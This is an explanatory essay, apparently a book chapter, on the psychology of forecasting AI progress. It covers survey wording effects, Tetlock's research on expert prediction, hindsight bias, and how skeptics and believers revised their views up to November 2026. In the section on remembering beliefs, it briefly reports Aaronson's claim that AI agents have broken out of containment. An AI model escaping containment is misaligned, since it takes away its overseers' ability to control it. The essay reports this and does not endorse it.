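Researchers who know how hard vision is can make the opposite mistake by counting up everything a machine would need. Karpathy did this in an October 2012 post, which he called "a depressing look" at the field, about the photograph of President Obama with his foot on a scale. To understand the picture, viewers have to recognize that some of the people are reflections in mirrors, that a man is standing on the scale, what Obama's foot is doing, and that the others are laughing because they know something the man doesn't.

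Each item on such a list of requirements is real knowledge, and the whole task looks hopeless if someone has to build each item separately. Suppose each of ten items has an 80% chance of being solved by some date. The chance of having all ten is about 11% if they are independent, but 80% if one kind of training supplies them all together. The list alone therefore doesn't show whether a very gloomy forecast or a fairly hopeful one is right.

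Listing the steps of an ordinary project helps people estimate how long it will take, because each step takes its own time. In 2004 the psychologists Justin Kruger and Matt Evans found that people who first listed the steps of a task, such as getting ready for an evening out, gave longer and usually more realistic estimates. In symbolic AI, somebody had to write down each fact, which also took time, so researchers trained in that tradition had good reason to count the facts. Language models didn't need separate work for each fact, because training on a huge amount of text taught them about scales, mirrors and practical jokes at the same time.

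Still, models don't always gain the abilities on Karpathy's list at the same time. A model that can explain the joke may misjudge where someone's foot is. The list was a good set of test questions, but it was wrong as a plan of work because nobody had to build a mirror detector and then a joke detector.

### Every task or every job

Most of the experiments above tested people who knew nothing about AI, but the AI Impacts surveys show that wording also affects AI researchers' answers. In the 2023 survey, researchers asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a median date of 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the median was 2116, according to the RAND Corporation's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The gap was 69 years. In the previous survey, the medians were 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years.

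Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every job. The date forecast for all occupations should therefore not be later than the date for all tasks. RAND explains the gap by saying that the question about occupations also includes the time businesses take to adopt the machines. But the survey's instructions were to consider "feasibility, not adoption", so respondents should have left that delay out, though some may have included it anyway.

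The questions asked beforehand may be another reason for the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, researchers estimated dates for several particular ones, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job and everything it involves will probably give a later date than someone who pictures "tasks" in general. The effect would be similar to that of Karpathy's list of facts about a photograph. This is only a guess, since the survey did not test what caused the gap.

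The inconsistency shows that many of these researchers had no settled view, though it does not show which date is too late, or whether both are. RAND estimates that wording can shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. A different question might have moved the researchers' forecast of 2054 for solving a problem as hard as the Millennium problems by a similar amount. Moving it 15 years earlier would have given 2039, which is still 13 years too late.

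## Psychological explanations: commitment, identity and reputation

People can misjudge exponential growth even when they have no stake in the answer, but many who doubted deep learning did have one, because they had spent years on rival methods or had watched colleagues lose funding after making big promises about AI. Nobody measured the motives of vision researchers in 2011, so the evidence on how such stakes affect judgment comes mostly from political forecasting, medical research and experiments with members of the public.

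### What experts do after a missed forecast

Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years asking experts to estimate the probabilities of political and economic events. He collected more than 82,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to Validea's *Forecasters are Usually Wrong, But Foxes Are Better At It*. Most of the experts did badly. Tetlock named two styles of thinking after an ancient Greek saying that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs explained most events with a single theory and, according to the online magazine Cato Unbound, said "moreover" more often than "however". Foxes drew on many theories, often said "maybe", and made better forecasts.

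Tetlock also checked how far experts changed their minds when events surprised them. He asked them beforehand how likely an event was if their own view was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, then gives how confident they should be in their view once they know what happened.

Suppose that early in 2012 a vision researcher gives a 10% chance that neural networks are the better method for photographs. The researcher thinks a network has a 50% chance of winning the next ImageNet challenge by ten points if networks are better, and a 1% chance if they aren't. A network then wins by ten points. The probability that networks are better and one wins by this margin was 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, and the probability that they aren't better and one still wins by this margin was 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009. The researcher's confidence that networks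 are better should therefore rise to 0.05 / 0.059, or about 85%.

Tetlock's experts moved less than this. According to a summary of his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* on Jason Collins's blog, foxes moved about 59% of the prescribed amount when surprised, and hedgehogs 19%. In this example, a fox would end up at 54% and a hedgehog at 24%, which is still odds of about three to one against networks. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction.

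Experts whose forecasts were wrong usually had an explanation. According to the investment research site CXO Advisory's summary of the book, the main ones were that the forecast was only wrong about the timing, that it had almost come true, or that the expert had been unlucky. For example, an expert who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could point out that the hard-liners' coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded.

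Such defenses are sometimes true. The Hypermind forecast for MATH would have been too high if Google had waited one more day to release its model. LeCun's view that networks in the 1980s lacked only computers and data is an "off on timing" defense of that decade's optimists, and the 2012 result supports it. The defenses are suspicious when people use them only for their misses, without asking which of their correct forecasts came from good luck.

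### Does science advance one funeral at a time?

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still doing research. The study used software to find papers on the same narrow topics as each scientist's recent work. It then compared the resulting 3,076 small subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive.

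After a scientist died, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The rise was about 38% for papers that were among the most cited 1% of their year. Most of the newcomers had done little or no work in the subfield before.

Few of the famous scientists had been in a position to keep outsiders out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they did not want to challenge a dominant figure. Fewer outsiders also seemed to enter subfields where the dead scientist's collaborators received more of the funding, though that difference could be due to chance.

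This resembles what Bengio said about students who avoided neural networks because they feared rejection. But it does not show that established scientists refuse to change their minds. Azoulay and colleagues write that studies have found little support for the idea that older scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories. The newcomers in their data mostly added ideas without overturning the old ones, and the researchers warn against applying the results to fields organized differently from the life sciences. In computer vision, outsiders won while the field's leaders were still alive.

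### Reviewers and new ideas

Reviewers of grant proposals can also hold back new ideas. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. In it, 142 researchers each scored 15 proposals, chosen at random from 150, without knowing who had written them. Researchers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower, on a 10-point scale, than those whose work was furthest from it. Ranking the proposals by the closest experts' scores alone moved the average proposal by about 32 places.

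Self-interest is a poor explanation for the experts' harsher scores. Senior and junior evaluators behaved similarly, and scores did not drop suddenly for proposals that might compete with an evaluator's own work. Boudreau and colleagues think experts are harsher because they see more of a proposal's flaws.

Boudreau and colleagues also found that the most novel fifth of proposals, measured by unusual combinations of keywords, got lower scores, though a little novelty helped. This result is weaker because nobody can assign novelty at random. It rests on 689 of the 2,130 evaluations, and without statistical adjustments for the type of proposal and its author, the penalty shrinks to about a tenth and could be due to chance. They acknowledge that very novel proposals may really be worse bets. Still, other funding studies suggest a similar pattern. *The geography of novel and atypical research*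 (2025) describes evidence that the European Research Council's selection process penalizes high-risk research.

Journals seem to behave differently. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) examined about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. It counted a manuscript as novel if it cited journals that papers rarely cite together. The average acceptance rate was 32%, and the rate for the most novel fifth was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the least novel fifth. The gap in favor of conventional manuscripts was larger, at 19.9 points. A manuscript can be both novel and conventional if most of its references are ordinary and a few are unusual.

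One reason for the difference may be that reviewers can examine the results in a manuscript but must judge a grant proposal before its results exist. Until October 2012, advocates of neural networks were like grant applicants, asking others to believe in a result on photographs that they did not yet have. Wang and Veugelers found in *Bias against Novelty in Science* that novel papers tend to win recognition late, and mostly from other fields. The paper on the 2012 network won recognition quickly, including from its own field. In his Communications of the ACM article, Malik counted 10,245 citations to the paper in under five years, and the vision researchers whose methods the network had beaten were among the first to build on it.

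The novelty studies are a poor fit for the neural network papers that conferences rejected in the 2000s, because the method was not new. Reviewers had known about it for twenty years and thought they had seen it fail. Their judgment may have been mistaken, but it came from experience rather than from an inability to understand an unfamiliar idea.

### The AI effect

The writer Pamela McCorduck observed in her 1979 history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, that each time someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied that this wasn't thinking. This was an early description of the AI effect. A common explanation is that people want some abilities to remain unique to humans.

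*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how the Stanford psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested this explanation. They listed ten human traits that AI shares, such as using logic and recognizing faces, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humor and feeling love. About 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human traits as more essential. In their account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin report the same pattern across four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants.

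But the participants did not rate the shared traits as less essential, although the researchers had expected them to. Those who had just read about AI thought logic was as essential to being human as those who had read about trees did. This finding matches only half of what McCorduck described, because the critics she described had also dismissed the task the machine had mastered. The experiments also measured views about being human, not about intelligence, and they took place before most people had used a chatbot.

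Studies of art give the identity explanation more direct support. In *Defending humankind* (2023), people liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as AI-made, especially if they believed that only humans can be creative. In *Moving the Goal Posts*, people rated a human-made sculpture. Those who had first judged an AI-made one gave more weight than those who had seen only human work to criteria that are less applicable to AI.

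None of this explains much about image classification. Vision researchers had spent their careers trying to make machines see, so they had little reason to be offended by a machine that could. They doubted one method of achieving it. People also don't take pride in being able to name a cat in a photograph. The AI effect sets in after a machine has succeeded, so it can't explain why earlier forecasts were too low.

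Some changes of criterion are also sensible. In 2019 researchers matched AlexNet's ImageNet score with a network that ignored how the parts of an object fit together. Anyone who had taken that score as proof of humanlike recognition was right to ask for a harder test. Such a correction is easier to tell from an excuse if the doubter names the next test in advance and accepts the result. Malik, for example, told Hinton to show results on the field's own photographs, and he accepted the result.

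### Why doubt was the safer thing to say

AI researchers had good reason to fear looking gullible. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and Britain cut its support for most AI research. Funding collapsed more widely in the late 1980s, when expert systems disappointed their buyers. The New York Times reported in 2005 that some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" so that people would not take them for dreamers. Undue pessimism is also a safer mistake than undue optimism because many researchers share it. A researcher who wrongly predicts success within ten years may be reminded of it for the rest of his career, as Herbert Simon was.

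Fear for one's reputation affects what people say in public more than what they believe, so it should matter less when they answer privately or for money. Yet the forecasts for mathematics were also far too low in Hypermind's contest, which paid for accuracy, and in AI Impacts' surveys, where no researcher had to defend a personal date. This fear may have made public statements more cautious, but most of these people seem to have said what they thought.

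The media also reward exaggeration. CXO Advisory notes that, in Tetlock's account, they prefer decisive, flamboyant experts ("hedgehogs") to those who hedge ("foxes"). A journalist who wants a quotation can use "AI will replace radiologists" or "deep learning is hitting a wall", but not "it depends on the supply of labeled images". This favors confident claims on both sides, so the public record probably makes the two camps look further apart than most researchers were.

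### Remembering what one believed

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as having been more likely once you know that it happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who did not know the outcome gave the British about a one in three chance of winning. Those who read the same passage but were told that the British had won judged that a British victory had been more likely than not. Their answers were much the same when he asked them to respond as if they didn't know the outcome.

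It also distorts people's memory of their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to Beijing and Moscow, and later asked them to recall their estimates. For events they thought had happened, the students tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had. Tetlock's experts did this too, and hedgehogs did it more than foxes.

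Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about skeptics who respond to each advance by saying that no one ever denied AI could do it, when they had denied it themselves. He recalls that twenty years ago even the most skeptical computer scientists would have agreed that AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving major mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, should worry them. Both have now happened. Hindsight could also bias his memory of what colleagues would have said, but he does apply the old test to himself.

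Interviews are therefore least reliable on the question of who doubted deep learning and what they doubted about it. Doubters who know the outcome may remember having been fairly open to neural networks. Other people who know it find it hard to see how a competent person could have doubted them in 2010. Documents from the time are a better guide. LeCun's 2008 slides list an accuracy of 20% for a convolutional network on Caltech101, which makes the doubts look much more reasonable than most later retellings do.

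### Who switched, and who did not

Vision researchers changed their minds quickly, which suggests that commitment was not the main cause of their doubts. If it had been, the field should have changed slowly, with young researchers leading and older ones holding out. Malik writes in Communications of the ACM that both skeptics and believers went back to their laboratories to test the result, and that the evidence was quite clear "within a year or two". He had been a professor at Berkeley since the 1980s, yet he helped to develop R-CNN.

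Most of these people had probably reasoned well from poor evidence. Before 2012 they had seen networks do badly on photographs, and when they saw one do well they changed their methods. But switching was also easy, since the code was free. It soon became advantageous too, because within a couple of years a paper without a neural network was hard to publish. People may have changed what they did faster than what they believed, but nobody surveyed vision researchers before and after the contest or interviewed those who quietly left the field.

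Most of the people who did not switch had objections that a lower error rate could not refute. Vapnik still disliked what he saw as brute force, and Marcus has stood by his main argument. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in 2023 that we can learn nothing about human language from language models, however well they write. Each had a theory about learning or the mind to defend, which is a deeper commitment than a preference for SIFT. Whether those theories are right is a separate question from whether a program can classify images, so holding out was not necessarily irrational. Commitment becomes the better explanation when someone predicts what networks can do, sees the prediction fail, and then says it was never central to their argument.

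### The believers had stakes too

The small group that kept working on neural networks through the 1990s and 2000s fit Tetlock's description of hedgehogs, because they had one big idea and held on to it while other methods did better on the field's benchmarks. The worst forecasters in Tetlock's study thought the same way, yet these researchers won the dispute. The economist John Cochrane wrote a defense of hedgehogs. In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner replied that each of Cochrane's arguments had already been discussed, either in Tetlock's 2005 book or in a 2010 symposium in the journal *Critical Review*.

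Part of the answer is that choosing what to work on is different from making a forecast. A researcher who gives an idea a 10% chance can sensibly spend a career on it if few others are trying and success would be very valuable. A field benefits from having some people like this, even though most of them will be wrong. People also tend to forget the ones who were wrong. Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to write down common sense as explicit rules, and worked on it until he died in 2023. He was as persistent as Hinton, but language models learned much of that knowledge from text instead.

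Money became a factor after the contest. Two months after the workshop in Florence, Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever auctioned their new company, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. Many leading believers in deep learning have since worked for companies whose value depends on rapid progress. Believers also defend failed forecasts in the same ways as Tetlock's experts. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that his forecast about radiologists had been about image analysis only, and was wrong on timing but not on direction. That may well be true, but in 2016 he had predicted it would take five years.

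Deep learning's supporters also changed their minds when the evidence was good. Most had thought unsupervised pretraining was essential, but they largely stopped using it for image classification after AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition without it. Supporters and skeptics changed their minds about this at about the same speed, probably because anyone could run the experiment.

### Changing one's mind in November 2026

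Forecasts about AI as a whole are harder to revise well because no contest settles them. On November 13, 2026, Patel (2026) announced such a revision in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year, he would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best human experts in every field, was at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, and expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

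Patel says he changed his mind because models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, yet one solved a Millennium problem in 88 hours in 2026. After three months inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's progress on well-specified tasks had doubled in speed within a year, mostly because of AI. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful new questions in mathematics. Patel answers that AI laboratories mainly need methods that work, not new theories. This is a fair reply, but it leaves out a difference in the computing power required. A computer can check a proof with little computation, while testing a new training method at full scale can occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

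In some ways this is a good example of how to revise a forecast. Patel stated both his old and new views with rough dates, and the change went against a position he had defended in public. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he recalls arguing for a year and a half that models' lack of basic learning abilities limits their usefulness. He was answering critics, including a reader who uses AI all day at work and sees no sign of recursive self-improvement. Patel also has an incentive to make dramatic forecasts, because they bring a podcaster more listeners than dull ones.

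The AI Futures Project had shortened its forecasts three days earlier. Everyone who wrote its update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects these and other revisions and describes them as responses to the METR report, so the revisions are much less than several independent pieces of evidence. Patel also thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for working with him on the essay. Anthropic had withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers had to take a good deal on trust, whereas in 2013 a skeptical vision researcher could download the network and try it.

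Good updating can be tested without knowing the future, because a forecaster's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Suppose someone sees a 25% chance of news that would raise their estimate to 50%, and otherwise expects to lower it to 10%. Their estimate today should be 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%. Forecasters who are fairly sure that next year's news will make them predict earlier dates should predict earlier dates now. Repeated revisions in the same direction are therefore a sign of updating too slowly. The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. Its 2025 scenario had AI taking over AI research in 2027, but before the November update even the forecaster who expected this soonest gave only even odds of it happening before 2029.

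In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) describes a "responsible" skeptic who admits what current systems can do, does not predict that deep learning is about to stall, and does not assume that human abilities depend on something machines can never have. This skeptic still doubts how fast and how large the changes will be. They may think that AI will speed up its own development less than Patel expects, or that the economy will take decades to adapt. Williams is sympathetic to this view and starts from the principle that extraordinary changes are rare. But he finds none of the arguments for the view decisive, and thinks that even the strongest do not refute the general direction of the forecasts.

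This gives up the claim that the method will not work and keeps the claim that it will not work soon. Skeptics who make this concession can't later say that they never denied the direction. Agreeing on direction settles little, however, since Hinton used the same word to excuse a forecast that had missed its date. Doubts about speed can be checked only if they include dates and numbers.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation published on November 27 (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI progress will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put the chance above 50%. They agreed that this is not a huge difference. Their forecasts for 2027 are much further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video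 game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.
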